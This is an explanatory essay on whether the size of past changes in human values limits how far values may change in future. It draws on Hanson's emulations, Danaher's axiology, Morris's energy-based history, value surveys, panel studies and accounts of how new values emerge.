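# Whether past changes in human values limit how far future values may change

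## The inference from past to future value change

Human values have changed a great deal over recorded history, and those changes are the main evidence about how values may change next. They may also be evidence of a limit on future change, since if no society has ever moved more than a certain distance from its ancestors' values, perhaps none ever will. This inference is harder to trust if the future contains computer copies of human brains or highly capable AI systems, because such minds could hold values that no human society has held.

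The end of legal slavery is a common example of a large past change in values. Most societies long held that slaves, and women, were morally inferior to men who owned property. A few people may always have contested this view, as the philosopher John Danaher notes in *Axiological Futurism* (2021), but the majority lived by it until the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Legal slavery is usually said to have ended in 1981, when Mauritania abolished it by presidential decree. The legal scholar Jean Allain (2020) rejects this simple account in *The Antislavery in Domestic Legislation Database*. Monash University's *Major new database reveals slavery is still not illegal in half the world's countries* reports that every country has ended the legal ownership of people, but 49% have still not made it a crime to enslave someone. The legal change was therefore less complete than people tend to think,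 and a change in law is only indirect evidence of what people value.

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes a society that illustrates a possible future change in values. Its inhabitants are "ems", short for whole-brain emulations. To make one, engineers scan a person's brain and build a computer model with the same cell features and connections, detailed enough to think and act much as that person would. Ems can make exact copies of themselves. At any moment, most ems are "spurs", copies that split off to do a few hours' work and then end or retire to a much slower existence (*Introduction* and opening chapters). An em deciding whether to end a spur asks "Do I want to remember this?" rather than "Should I die?"

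In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman goes further and argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extends the argument to any intelligent software that is easy to copy, and compares the resulting groups to social insects. Human beings have often died for their families and nations, but giving up one's existence several times a week to complete office work would be unfamiliar. Hanson describes many of the book's conclusions as weak guesses, and this report treats the case as a possibility rather than a forecast.

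### Values and the ways they change

A value is something that a person, group or system treats as good or bad in itself and uses to guide its choices. Values differ from beliefs about facts, but the two are easy to confuse in unfamiliar cases. An em who thinks that ending a spur is like forgetting a dull meeting may care about survival as much as anyone does, and disagree only about what survival requires. An em who agrees that the spur dies, and does not mind, has a different value. Hanson's text supports both readings, because he writes that ems do not regard the end of a spur as a death and also that they fear the death of their own particular copy much less than humans would.

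Value change is a change in what people value, who counts morally, or how people rank the things they value. The ranking alone can change. De Wildt and Schweizer give the example of nuclear energy, where safety became more important after accidents. People can also keep an abstract value but change what they think it requires. Danaher's example is justice, which some people have come to understand as including progressive taxation.

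Danaher gives the most systematic account of what can change. A value system, or "axiology", has four elements:

- a list of what is good and what is bad
- an account of who counts morally, meaning whose benefit or harm matters
- a ranking of these goods and beings, which also settles which goods matter in themselves and which only as means
- an attitude owed to the things of value, for instance that one should produce as much of them as possible, or that one should protect them.

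Danaher then names three ways such a system can change. The moral circle, meaning the beings who count, can grow or shrink. People can add goods and bads to the list or remove them, as many industrial societies did when religion lost influence and sex before marriage stopped counting as bad. And people can rank goods or beings differently. The end of slavery can be described either as slaves entering the moral circle or as their rising within it. The rise of fascism, on Danaher's reading, shrank the circle or lowered some people's rank within it, so past changes have gone in more than one direction.

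There are four elements here, but Danaher lists only three kinds of change. He leaves out a change in the attitude owed to values, which could matter a good deal. Two societies might agree that happiness is good and that everyone's happiness counts equally, but one might respect each person's happiness while the other tries to fill the universe with as much happiness as it can. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster's *Future value change* covers most of this omission by adding a fourth kind, a change in the preferred pattern of outcomes, such as a shift from maximising a good to making sure that everyone has enough of it.

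Danaher uses the term "axiological possibility space" for all the combinations of goods, beings, rankings and attitudes that anyone could hold, and presumes that this space is far larger than anyone can imagine. Much of it is of little interest. For example, nobody needs to plan for a society that recognises no good except the pleasure of scratching one's knees, even though such a society is possible in principle.

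Advanced AI, the other possible source of unfamiliar values, means machines that can replace people in most kinds of mental work. Its most capable form would be superintelligence. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines this as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Hanson counts brain emulations (ems) as a kind of AI, but it helps to keep them separate when studying values, because an em starts with the values of the person whose brain it copies, while other AI systems may learn from human data without copying anyone in particular.

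These definitions don't determine whether a change is an improvement. Danaher divides the study of future values into a predictive branch, about what people will value, and a normative branch, about what they ought to value. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) states that future agents will have values and moral views different from ours, but leaves open how far people today should defer to those views.

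### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the inference from past to future value change runs as follows.

1. Past value changes had a certain maximum size.
2. The record of past changes is representative of the changes that could happen.
3. The process that produced the past changes will continue.
4. So future value changes will stay within that maximum size.

The claim about a maximum is close to trivial if the sizes of changes can be compared, since any finite list of changes then has a largest member. Most of the dispute concerns representativeness and continuity, which can fail separately. A town's flood records may be unrepresentative if they cover only a century, so an ordinary storm may still bring more water than any on record. Continuity may fail if someone builds a dam upstream, because the records describe the river as it was before the dam.

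Human history is a short sample in the first sense. Danaher, drawing on Karl Popper's criticism of prediction in social science, calls it a single unique event that nobody can rerun to see what else might have happened. Continuity depends on the process that produced past changes. Danaher divides the causes of value change into intellectual ones, such as new arguments or the discovery of an inconsistency, and material ones, such as new technology, and expects the two to feed each other. Abolition probably had both kinds of cause, since people argued against slavery and mechanisation removed some of the need for slave labour. Arguments and new technology would presumably still affect ems, but Shulman's pressures come from copying whole adult minds, which has no precedent in human history.

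Even if both premises hold, the kind of limit they support depends on what "representative" means. If it means that the record already includes a change as large as any that could happen, the conclusion follows with certainty, but the premise assumes what is in dispute. If it means only that the record is a fair sample, the limit is only probable, and it can be loose. Suppose *n* past changes and one future change are all drawn independently from the same source, with no ties in size. Each of the *n* + 1 changes is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the future one exceeds every past one is 1/(*n* + 1). Hanson counts three great transitions in the last few million years: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. If these are treated as three draws, the chance that the next transition is larger than all of them is one in four. The chance that at least one of the next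 *m* transitions exceeds every past one is *m*/(*n* + *m*), which is one half for the next three. This calculation does not show how much larger such a transition would be.

Small shifts in attitudes within one society are hardly independent, and they may have little bearing on what happens when the whole way of life changes. Counting each one as a separate draw would make *n* much larger and the limit look much firmer than is justified. Showing that a limit is certain would need a different sort of argument, for example that minds of a given kind cannot hold values beyond some point.

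A limit may also apply to the speed of value change, meaning how much values change in a given time, such as a generation, or to its distance, meaning how far values can ever get from where they started. If no generation changes its values by more than some amount *s*, then *n* generations can still change them by as much as *n* times *s*, so the total can keep growing unless later changes cancel earlier ones. Hanson describes one such reversal, arguing that as industry made people richer, they drifted back from the values of farmers, such as conformity and religion, towards those of foragers, such as tolerance and leisure. On this account, values have changed more in total than the difference between foragers' values and ours would suggest.

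Emulations complicate the idea of a speed limit on value change, because the limit could apply per calendar year or per year of experience. Hanson's typical emulation, or em, runs at about a thousand times human speed. Even if em values changed no faster per year of experience than human values have, they could move as far in one calendar year as ours did in a thousand.

### Similar, smaller or larger change

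One can reason from the past without accepting the strict inference. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Hopster say that since moral revolutions have happened before, it seems plausible that they will happen again. Inferring that moral revolutions will recur is much safer than inferring anything about their size.

Hanson comes closest to the view that future change will be similar in size. Hanson estimates that our descendants' habits and attitudes will probably differ from ours about as much as ours differ from our ancestors'. The ems in Hanson's scenario reject many values that people now hold dear, but Hanson describes them as no stranger than we would look to our own ancestors. This expectation sets no upper limit on change. In the same book, Hanson calls the biggest past changes "a weak basis" for judging the size of future ones and warns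 that the real future will probably be stranger than the scenario. Hanson also predicts less change in the very long run, once innovation runs out, so the answer depends on the period in question.

According to Danaher, many futurists assume, mostly without arguing for it, that technology will be transformed while values stay roughly fixed or change within a narrow range. People may be prone to this assumption. In *The end of history illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past decade, or would change in the next. At every age, people reported a lot of past change and predicted little to come. Christian Jarrett objects in *The "end of history illusion" illusion* (2013) that the study relied on people's memories of themselves and lacked data on actual change. Participants may have exaggerated how different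 they used to be. Even if the illusion is real, the study concerns change in individuals over ten years, which is very different from change in a civilisation over centuries.

Jim Buhler, a researcher on the long-term future, mentions the illusion in *Predicting what future people value* as something to watch for. Buhler thinks our descendants' values are quite unlikely to resemble ours closely, because values have changed notably through history and there is no reason to suppose that the present is special enough to end the pattern. This argument counts against the smaller answer, but it doesn't support a maximum or, by itself, the larger answer.

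The case for larger change depends on new mechanisms. Shulman leans this way, at least on the risks, warning that closely coordinated groups of copied minds could override human values. Danaher's position is less clear. The space of possible values may be unimaginably large, but Danaher's sketch of the coming decades uses familiar goods: self-reliance in a society built around individual intelligence, cohesion in one built around groups, and leisure and abundance in one that leaves its thinking to machines. Danaher concedes that this last society still treats humans as the main beings who matter, and that a society run by AI might not.

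Buhler's research questions usefully separate the reasons for expecting less change from the reasons for expecting more. As reasons for expecting less, Buhler lists lock-in, a state in which a society's governing values stop changing for a very long time, and some form of moral convergence. Either would make values more stable, contrary to the premise that the old process of change continues. Buhler thinks a sudden lock-in caused by advanced AI is probably the most credible way for future values to stay close to ours.

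Buhler lists advanced AI again among the factors that could make values change more, along with whole-brain emulation, space colonisation and faster value drift. Value drift is change that nobody chose and that earlier holders of the values might reject. Faster drift would mainly affect how quickly values change. Colonisation would put societies too far apart to share a culture, and Hanson expects them to fragment for that reason, so values might change in many directions at once. Buhler also asks whether competition would select for some values over others, and cites work by Hanson and Bostrom on how compassion might lose out to values better suited to a race for space. Buhler includes a global catastrophe as well, but does not say whether it would increase or reduce change.

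## How the size of a value change is measured, and how large past changes were

Whether new mechanisms would produce a larger change than any in the past depends on what "larger" means. A change can be larger because it moves more importance from some values to others, involves more people, alters more basic principles, or has a result that earlier people would have rejected more strongly. One change can be larger than another by one of these measures and smaller by a different one. Suppose nearly everyone in one country comes to care slightly more about leisure and slightly less about work, while in another country a tenth of the population stops thinking that foreigners matter at all. The shift towards leisure involves more people, but the loss of concern for foreigners alters a more basic principle, and the grandparents of those involved would probably have objected to it more.

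### How much weight moves

The easiest measure to calculate treats a society's values as a list with a weight beside each one. A weight represents how much the value counts when people have to choose, and all the weights add up to 1. If a value has weight *w* before the change and *v* after it, the size of the whole change is half the sum of the absolute differences:

*D* = ½ × Σ |*v* − *w*|

The sum covers every value that has some weight before or after. Halving it corrects for double counting, since any weight lost by one value is gained by others. *D* is the share of the total weight that has moved, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete replacement).

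Imagine a society that cares about honour, piety and comfort, and then acquires a value it never had before.

| Value | Before | After | Difference | After, on the old list only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honour | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Piety | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Comfort | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| New value | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |

The differences add up to 1, so *D* is 0.5, and half of what the society cares about is new. Suppose a researcher studies the society with a questionnaire written before the change. It has no question about the new value, so the researcher sees only the weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each by 0.5, so that they add up to 1, gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. These are the old weights, so the measured change is zero.

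The old questionnaire shows no change whenever the new value takes weight from the old values in proportion to their weights, even if it takes 99% of the total and *D* is 0.99. If the new value takes proportionally more from some values than from others, the questionnaire detects part of the change. With final weights of 0.1 for honour, 0.2 for piety, 0.2 for comfort and 0.5 for the new value, *D* is again 0.5, but the old list gives only 0.2. Leaving out a new value can make the measured change too small but never too large, because *D* equals the sum of all the losses, and rescaling raises every old weight that survives, which makes each loss look smaller.

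People do not really give their values exact weights, and some would refuse to trade piety for any amount of comfort. *D* also cannot exceed 1, the distance between any two societies with no values in common. It therefore treats replacing honour with kindness as just as large a change as replacing it with the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Future changes cannot exceed 1 either, but this limit comes from how *D* is calculated, not from history.

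### Breadth, depth and rejection

Philosophers who write about moral revolutions have proposed criteria that do not depend on weights. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions* (Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, 2022) reviews about twenty years of these proposals, nearly all of which require a change across a whole community. Lowe's definition comes closest to a number. On his definition, a moral revolution happens when a substantial majority of a society or subculture accepts a general moral belief that a substantial majority used to reject. This depends on how many people accept the belief, not on how far each person has moved. Averages, however, can hide how many people changed. If half a society moves from honour to comfort while the other half moves from comfort to honour, the average weights stay the same even though everyone has changed.

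Most of these writers also want a revolution to be radical or deep. Robert Baker looks for an inversion, in which something people used to praise becomes deplorable, or the reverse. Buchanan judges depth by the kind of principle involved, and regards the acceptance that animals have moral standing as a change at the deepest level, because it alters which beings count. Even after a change this deep, people may give animals' interests very little weight when choosing what to eat. Walden adds pervasiveness, the number of moral concepts a change affects. Klenk and colleagues find that writers mean substantially different things by depth and radicality, so there is no agreed scale for comparing the depth of abolition with that of the new view of animals.

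Novelty is another common criterion. Many of the standard cases involve a new concept or way of living, although Baker allows for counter-revolutions that return a community to an earlier outlook. One of these could greatly change how much weight nearly everyone gives to different values without introducing anything new.

Rejection is the hardest of these to measure. To estimate how far values have moved from their starting point, we would want to know how strongly earlier people would have rejected what came later, but we can't ask them, and most left nothing in writing. Appiah and Kitcher describe how later people see earlier ones. Appiah's sign of a revolution is that people look back at an old practice and wonder what they were thinking, and Kitcher writes that the old behaviour comes to seem appalling and puzzling. The two reactions need not match. A tolerant woman may find her great-grandfather's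 intolerance easy to understand, while he would have found her way of life monstrous.

Researchers also disagree about speed. Appiah thinks of a revolution as a large change in a short time, but Baker notes that many generations may pass between the first dissenters and a change in what a community does. Klenk and colleagues suggest that a revolution can build slowly before behaviour changes suddenly. If so, the measured speed depends heavily on the starting date chosen, even though the difference between the old outlook and the new one stays the same.

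### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

*Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), by the historian and archaeologist Ian Morris, gives the longest account of past value change. It begins in a Greek village in 1982, where an old man rode past on a donkey while his wife walked beside him carrying a heavy sack. When a student asked why she was not riding, the man answered that she did not have a donkey. The answer shocked the visitors, but the old man apparently thought the question was simple-minded. Morris sets out to explain this difference.

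Three systems of values have followed one another over about 20,000 years, each suited to a way of getting energy. Foragers, who hunt and gather wild plants, tend to value equality over most kinds of hierarchy and are fairly tolerant of violence. Farmers tend to value hierarchy and tolerate less violence. People in societies that burn fossil fuels tend to value most kinds of equality and tolerate very little violence.

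Competition between societies connects the energy to the values, as Pitetti (2017) explains in a review titled *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Farming needs a large workforce and a complicated division of labour. Communities could reject inequality, but those that accepted it and kept internal peace were more likely to survive, so nearly all farming societies ended up with similar values. Ranalli (2016) explains the other two stages in *Fueling Value Change*. Foragers move about with few possessions and can leave a group whose leader bullies them, which makes hierarchy hard to establish. Fossil fuels brought a more dynamic economy, in which societies that encouraged individual initiative had an advantage.

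On this account, attitudes to hierarchy reversed when foragers became farmers and largely reversed back when farmers became industrial people, much as in Hanson's story of industrial people drifting towards foragers' values. Attitudes to violence moved in the same direction at both steps. The biggest gaps over hierarchy are therefore between farmers and the other two groups, while the biggest gap over violence is between foragers and industrial people. Morris does not treat these gaps as limits on the future. He expects people to abandon many of today's values and move to a fourth system of values when they stop relying on fossil fuels. In his theory, any limits on values come from the energy source, so a new source would bring new limits.

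Morris can't interview people who lived 15,000 years ago, so he relies on archaeology, anthropology and history. He sorts this evidence into what he calls ideal types, accepting that they lose some realism in exchange for clarity. Two of the four commentators whose replies appear in the book think they lose too much. The historian Jonathan Spence, in a chapter that discusses the limitations of measuring historical values, finds the picture bland and says it gives no sense of what life in these societies was like. The classicist Richard Seaford argues that classical Athens was a farming society that doesn't fit the farming type, and that Morris can't dismiss it as a minor qualification. Morris replies that all scholars simplify and that the right amount depends on the problem, but Pitetti sides with the critics.

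The Athenian case suggests that the ideal types exaggerate how much values changed between ages. Ranalli reports that Morris treats maritime cities such as Athens and Venice as exceptions that gained extra energy through trade and so developed something like modern values early. If that is right, some people held roughly our views about equality well within the farming age. Ranalli also objects that Morris leaves out pastoralists, herding peoples whose values included toughness, loyalty, honour and often belligerence. They became the ruling class over farmers in Egypt, Mesopotamia, China and elsewhere. A single farming society could therefore contain warriors who liked hierarchy and violence much more than the farmers did, a difference that is lost when one ideal type represents ten thousand years.

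The choice of values probably matters more. Morris compares only attitudes to hierarchy and violence, and suspects that most other values would show similar patterns. Ranalli disagrees and thinks this selection overstates how much values changed between eras. In Ranalli's view, security and autonomy, which Morris does not discuss, have mattered in every era. Farmers gave up some autonomy for security, aristocrats gave up some security for autonomy, and industrial societies have let more people have both. If attitudes to hierarchy and violence carried 0.3 of a society's total weight, a complete reversal of both would give a *D* of at most 0.3, provided everything else stayed the same.

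Behaviour can also change without any change in values. Morris describes how he and a companion arrived in Kenya determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with poorly paid local staff, but found they could not manage alone and hired local women to fetch water and cook. He takes this as evidence that life in a farming society pushed them towards farming values. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same fossil-fuel economy, and that Morris had already been living off the labour of poorer countries while in England, where the inequality was harder to see. The objection seems fair, and it applies to any attempt to infer values from behaviour, including most of what historians can say about prehistory.

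### Four decades of surveys

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries directly about their values since 1981. This removes much of the guesswork, but the record covers only about forty years. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) analysed the answers of 406,185 people in 76 countries to 40 questions that appeared in all seven rounds. They put every answer on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged the answers within each country, and measured how much these averages varied between countries.

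The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. It grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution, 61% on euthanasia and 42% on the importance of obedience in children. Most of the growing disagreement was about tolerance and individual freedom, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world.

These percentages measure how much countries disagree, not how much their values changed. If acceptance of divorce rose by 0.3 in every country, the disagreement would not grow. Averages for individual countries better show how far values moved, and Jackson and Medvedev report several.

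| Question | Country | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce is justifiable (0 to 1) | Australia | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| | Pakistan | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Homosexuality is justifiable (0 to 1) | Canada | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| | Hong Kong | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Obedience is important in a child | Australia | 39% | 18% |
| | Pakistan | 32% | 49% |
| Responsibility is important in a child | Hong Kong | 19% | 52% |
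| | Canada | 53% | 47% |

The figures for Australia and Pakistan compare each country's first and last surveys, and those for Canada and Hong Kong run from 2000 to about 2020. The largest shift in the table is 33 percentage points, for responsibility in Hong Kong, and no other exceeds about 0.3 of the available range. Jackson and Medvedev chose these cases to illustrate divergence, so the full data may well contain larger shifts.

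All 40 questions were already in the 1981 survey, so the data can't show whether people in some country have since come to care deeply about something that nobody thought to ask about then. Jackson and Medvedev also found that two dimensions account for 80.7% of the variation between countries, and the main one runs roughly from obedience and tradition to tolerance and personal freedom. Human values may mostly vary along a couple of dimensions, or the result may just reflect what the survey's designers chose to ask. Jackson and Medvedev accept that different questions could give different results.

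The divergence seems to have slowed. In 33 countries with data for the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, values grew more distinctive between the 1990s and the 2000s, but there was no significant change after that. Projecting the early trend forward would have overestimated the later divergence, but two decades without significant change would be a poor basis for expecting no further divergence.

Researchers partly disagree about how widespread the change in values has been. The political scientist Christian Welzel uses the term *emancipative values* for support for personal freedom and choice. According to the review *Cultures and Persons*, he found these values rising in almost every country sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. On the seven questions where answers diverged most, Jackson and Medvedev found such values rising in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but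 stable across Asia and Africa. The conflict may be small, because a continent's average can stay flat while values rise slowly in some of its countries. Welzel also estimated some missing early figures by extending a country's later rate of change backwards. These estimates assume steady change, so they are weak evidence of how far a country's values have actually moved.

Rules about everyday conduct have changed much less. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) compares ratings from 22 societies in 2000–2003 and 2023–2024. Participants rated, on a six-point scale, how appropriate it is to do 12 things, such as flirt, argue or cry, in ten settings, such as a bus or a funeral. The biggest shift was for crying, whose average rating rose by 0.56 points. The rating for listening to music on headphones rose by 0.48, while flirting fell by 0.34 and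 arguing by 0.31. After adjustment for age, sex and the kind of behaviour, the overall rise in permissiveness was only 0.03 points.

The small changes were surprisingly uniform, and crying gained acceptance in all 22 societies. People became stricter about vulgar behaviour, though the researchers had expected them to become more relaxed. It is hard to say how much of this is a change in values, since people may mind headphones less because they are used to them. The comparison covers only two dates, so it would also miss any norm that changed a lot and then changed back.

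### Changing minds or changing generations

A country's average values can change because adults change their minds, or because young people with different views replace older people. If most adults keep the values they formed early in life, a society's values can't change much faster than its generations turn over.

Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, can help to separate the two. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), Kiley and Vaisey used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Suppose someone answers a question differently the second time she is asked. If she has really changed her mind, her third answer should stay close to her second. If she has a settled view and her second answer was a temporary departure from it, her third should tend to move back towards that view. Kiley and Vaisey built a model that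 allows for both patterns and applied it to 183 attitudes and behaviours in panels from 2006 to 2014. The results were mixed, but on the whole they fitted settled views somewhat better. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021), they applied a different statistical method to more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions people had formed before adulthood.

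A panel that runs for only a few years could miss slow change, so Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six much longer panel studies and found that people keep changing in lasting ways as they move through life. These lasting changes were fairly small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a lot from year to year. Lersch and the two earlier papers agree more than they first appear to, since all three found that adults do change, but usually not by much.

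A rough calculation shows how much generational turnover alone can change a society's average answer to a question. Suppose that adults live from 18 to 78, that every age group is the same size, and that nobody changes their mind. After 20 years, a third of the adults are newcomers. If the newcomers score *d* higher on average than the people who died, the society's average has risen by *d*/3. Canada's average for whether homosexuality is justifiable rose by 0.25 in about 20 years. Turnover alone would produce that rise only if *d* were 0.75, for example if the people who died averaged 0.2 and the newcomers 0.95. A gap that large is possible but seems unlikely, so many Canadian adults probably did change their minds, unless migration accounts for much of the rise. Generational turnover slows change, but it does not seem to have set a firm limit on how fast answers to this question could shift.

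Jarrett objected that the "end of history illusion" study had no data on actual change, and the panel evidence provides some. If lasting change in adults is usually modest, the participants' predictions of little change may have been more accurate than their memories of a lot. The comparison is loose, because the study covered personality and tastes as well as values, and asked about a full ten years. Even so, it makes the study weaker evidence that people underestimate future value change.

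### Beings and practices that lost standing

Writers on moral change tend to choose examples they approve of. *The Structure of Moral Revolutions* (Pleasants 2018), for instance, discusses the radical changes since the nineteenth century by which people came to see others as moral equals whatever their colour, gender or sexuality. Klenk and colleagues think the cases philosophers study are probably subject to selection bias. The main exception they mention is Baker's discussion of Nazi medical ethics as a revolution for the worse.

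The essayist Gwern similarly criticizes the idea of an expanding moral circle, in which people come to care first about their families, then their nations, then humanity and finally animals. In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern argues that this history leaves out everything people stopped caring about. Gods are the largest group. In Herodotus's *Histories*, a messenger meets the god Pan, who complains of the city's neglect, and the authorities take the report seriously and remedy it. Some animals also lost their protection as sacred beings and now live on factory farms.

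The dead have lost a great deal too. In many societies people fed their ancestors, tended their graves and held land partly on their behalf. In an example Gwern takes from Richard Dawkins, William of Wykeham founded New College, Oxford, in 1379 and provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, largely to pray for his soul. The college now has one chaplain, and Wykeham gets two prayers a year. People also dug up Egyptian mummies and burned them as fuel or ground them into paint.

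Gwern also points to practices that have come and gone. Some northern European countries used little judicial torture under their own early governments, a lot under Rome, less after Rome fell, and more again when rulers revived Roman law. They later abandoned it. Attitudes to abortion and infanticide have also moved back and forth. Gwern ends by asking whether "shifting circle" would be a better name than "expanding circle".

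Many of these cases may be changes in belief, however. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who pointed out that people stopped executing witches because they stopped believing witches existed, which is no moral advance. Likewise, someone who makes no sacrifices to Pan because they don't believe he exists may agree with an ancient Greek about what gods deserve. Gwern partly answers this by noting that most people today are not atheists, yet believers commonly let profitable building projects go ahead on sacred sites. That does look like a change in how much weight people give to the sacred. The dead are a better example than the gods because everyone agrees that they existed, although people still disagree about whether anything can harm them now. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the narrowing remains after excluding changes in belief.

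Even a much weaker version of the claim that the moral circle has also lost members affects how one measures past change. If three kinds of being enter the circle and three others leave, six have changed status, but the circle stays the same size. Counting only the entries gives three changes, and comparing the circle's size before and after gives none. Including the losses makes the measured change larger, which loosens any limit one might infer from it.

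### The largest change under each measure

For weight, the country averages above moved by up to about a third of the scale on a single question over two to four decades. Morris's history suggests bigger movements over thousands of years, including a reversal in how people ranked equality and hierarchy, but contains no comparable figure. *D* can't be calculated for a whole value system because nobody has a complete list of what any past society valued. The surveys use fixed lists that leave out new values, so the true changes may be larger than the results suggest.

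Measured by the share of people involved, past changes may already have come close to the maximum. Pitetti notes that Morris thinks his scheme describes the values of about 95% of everyone who has ever lived. If so, the changes that came with farming and fossil fuels eventually reached most of humanity. No future change can involve more than everybody, but that limit doesn't depend on what happened in the past.

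There is no agreed unit for measuring how deep a change in values is. Past societies have changed their views about which beings count morally, which on Buchanan's view is as deep as moral change goes, and some of those changes excluded beings that had previously counted. Deeper changes may still be possible. If Ranalli is right that people in every era have cared about security and autonomy, a society that stopped caring about either would have changed in a way that no society on record has.

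Past change looks largest when measured by how strongly earlier people would have rejected later values. According to Morris, most people in the 10,000 years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite of what most people now think about democracy, gender equality and inequality of wealth. Many of them would presumably have rejected a modern democracy on almost every point, but they would have understood the disagreement, since they too had views on who should rule and who should obey. A society whose main concerns meant nothing to them might have provoked a stronger rejection, or only bafflement. There is no past case from which to judge how much stronger the rejection could be.

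## What counts as a new value

A later society would probably baffle its ancestors most if it cared about something that none of them had ever cared about. Whether this has happened depends on what counts as a new value. On a strict definition, a value is new only if nobody can restate it as a reinterpretation or re-ranking of values that people already held. Several more ordinary changes can look like the arrival of a new value, and an imaginary town helps to tell them apart. Suppose its people used to put up with noise at night, but now object to it strongly. This could happen in at least four ways without any new value:

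- They have always valued respect for neighbours, and now think that respect requires quiet. They have reinterpreted an old value.
- They have always liked quiet, but used to care more about the profits of the town's taverns. They have re-ranked two old values.
- They have always kept quiet for the sake of the sick, and now do the same for nesting birds. They have applied an old value to new beings.
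- They have learned that broken sleep damages the heart, and want quiet for the sake of their health. They prize a new means to an old end.

The townspeople would have a new value if they came to treat silence as good in itself, even where noise would disturb nobody, and nothing they had valued before gave them a reason to do so.

To test whether people value something only as a means, we can imagine that it no longer serves its purpose. If the townspeople would lose interest in quiet on learning that noise is harmless, they value quiet only for the sake of health. The other three changes need a different test. We can imagine telling someone from the old town every relevant fact and letting her change the meaning, ranking and reach of her values. If she can then agree with her descendants in every case, and for the same reasons, their value is not new.

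This restatement test needs some restrictions, because any value can be described as a new view of "what is good", and every value would then count as old. The woman may use only values that people in the old town held, and none so general that it covers everything. Deciding which values are too general is partly a matter of judgement, and many disagreements about whether a particular value is new result from differences in that judgement. A society may also adopt a value that is new to it but that another society has held for centuries. A value that no society had held before would be the most useful evidence about how far values can change.

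### How technology gives rise to values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a typology of value change in *Design for value change* (2018), mainly to help people design technology that suits future values as well as present ones. *Value Change and Technological Design* (2023), by Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues including van de Poel, describes five types of value change.

| Type of change | Example | New value in the strict sense? |
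|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | Disputed |
| A value becomes relevant to a technology | Mental health, after noise from wind turbines bothered people nearby | No |
| Priorities change | Car designers pay more attention to cyclists and pedestrians | No |
| The meaning of a value changes | Privacy comes to concern data more than rooms | Disputed |
| The detailed requirements change | The European Union outlaws battery cages for the sake of animal welfare | No |

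Van Der Weij and colleagues use the word "new" more loosely than the strict definition allows. They call mental health a new value in wind turbine design, although people valued it long before turbines existed. The looser usage matters little in engineering, because designers have to address complaints about mental health whether or not the value is new. They also accept that the same change can fall under different types. For example, the shift towards protecting pedestrians can be described more abstractly as a change in what safety requires, with no change in the ranking of values. They have no separate type for applying a value to new beings or for valuing a new means.

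*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) uses the philosophy of John Dewey to explain how values emerge. In this account, values are tools that people use to judge situations, carried over from earlier experience and partly shared. Change begins with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, in which people feel uneasy but can't yet say what the problem is. New technology often creates such situations. People's immediate reactions may clash with their existing values, so they try to work out what is wrong and what to do about it. If a solution keeps working, it may spread and become a general value.

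Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate this with Jane, who is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants them all, but she also values justice, and she decides that justice allows her three slices because she is hungrier than he is. Van de Poel and Kudina call this reinterpretation of an old value "value dynamism" if it applies only to that lunch, and "value adaptation" if Jane and many others meet similar cases and come to think of justice in general as distribution according to need.

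Their third process, "value emergence", creates a value that isn't an adaptation of an older one. They imagine a society with no idea of justice or sharing. People who have food keep it, which angers those who don't. Because everyone sometimes goes without, people find that sharing works better. Sharing starts as a local habit, or "proto-value", and becomes a full value once people apply it to situations unlike the ones in which it arose.

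Van de Poel and Kudina argue that unease requires no prior value. Someone can feel that something is wrong, try out her old values, and find that none of them helps. This is their reply to the objection that a new value could never get started because people always judge new situations by the values they already have. Their account of how people come to care about things seems plausible, but sharing in the bread example isn't yet a new value in the strict sense. People take up sharing because it prevents hunger and anger, which they already disliked. It is a new means to old ends until somebody cares about sharing even where it prevents neither.

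Dewey would have rejected this criticism, because he thought that every end is provisional and also serves as a means to something further. On his view, a means can gradually become an end. That is probably accurate, but it leaves no definite point at which a new value appears.

### Sustainability

Sustainability is the standard example of a value that emerged recently. Van de Poel and Kudina write that until the 1960s, people mostly thought of economic and technological development as steady progress. Pesticides, nuclear disasters and other harms made them doubt this, and television helped spread the news. Sustainability has been a prominent global concern since the Brundtland report on sustainable development in 1987. Van de Poel and Kudina argue that no older value was enough on its own to deal with the conflict between development and the limits to growth. Hopster also doubts that sustainability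 reduces to any of the goods philosophers usually list.

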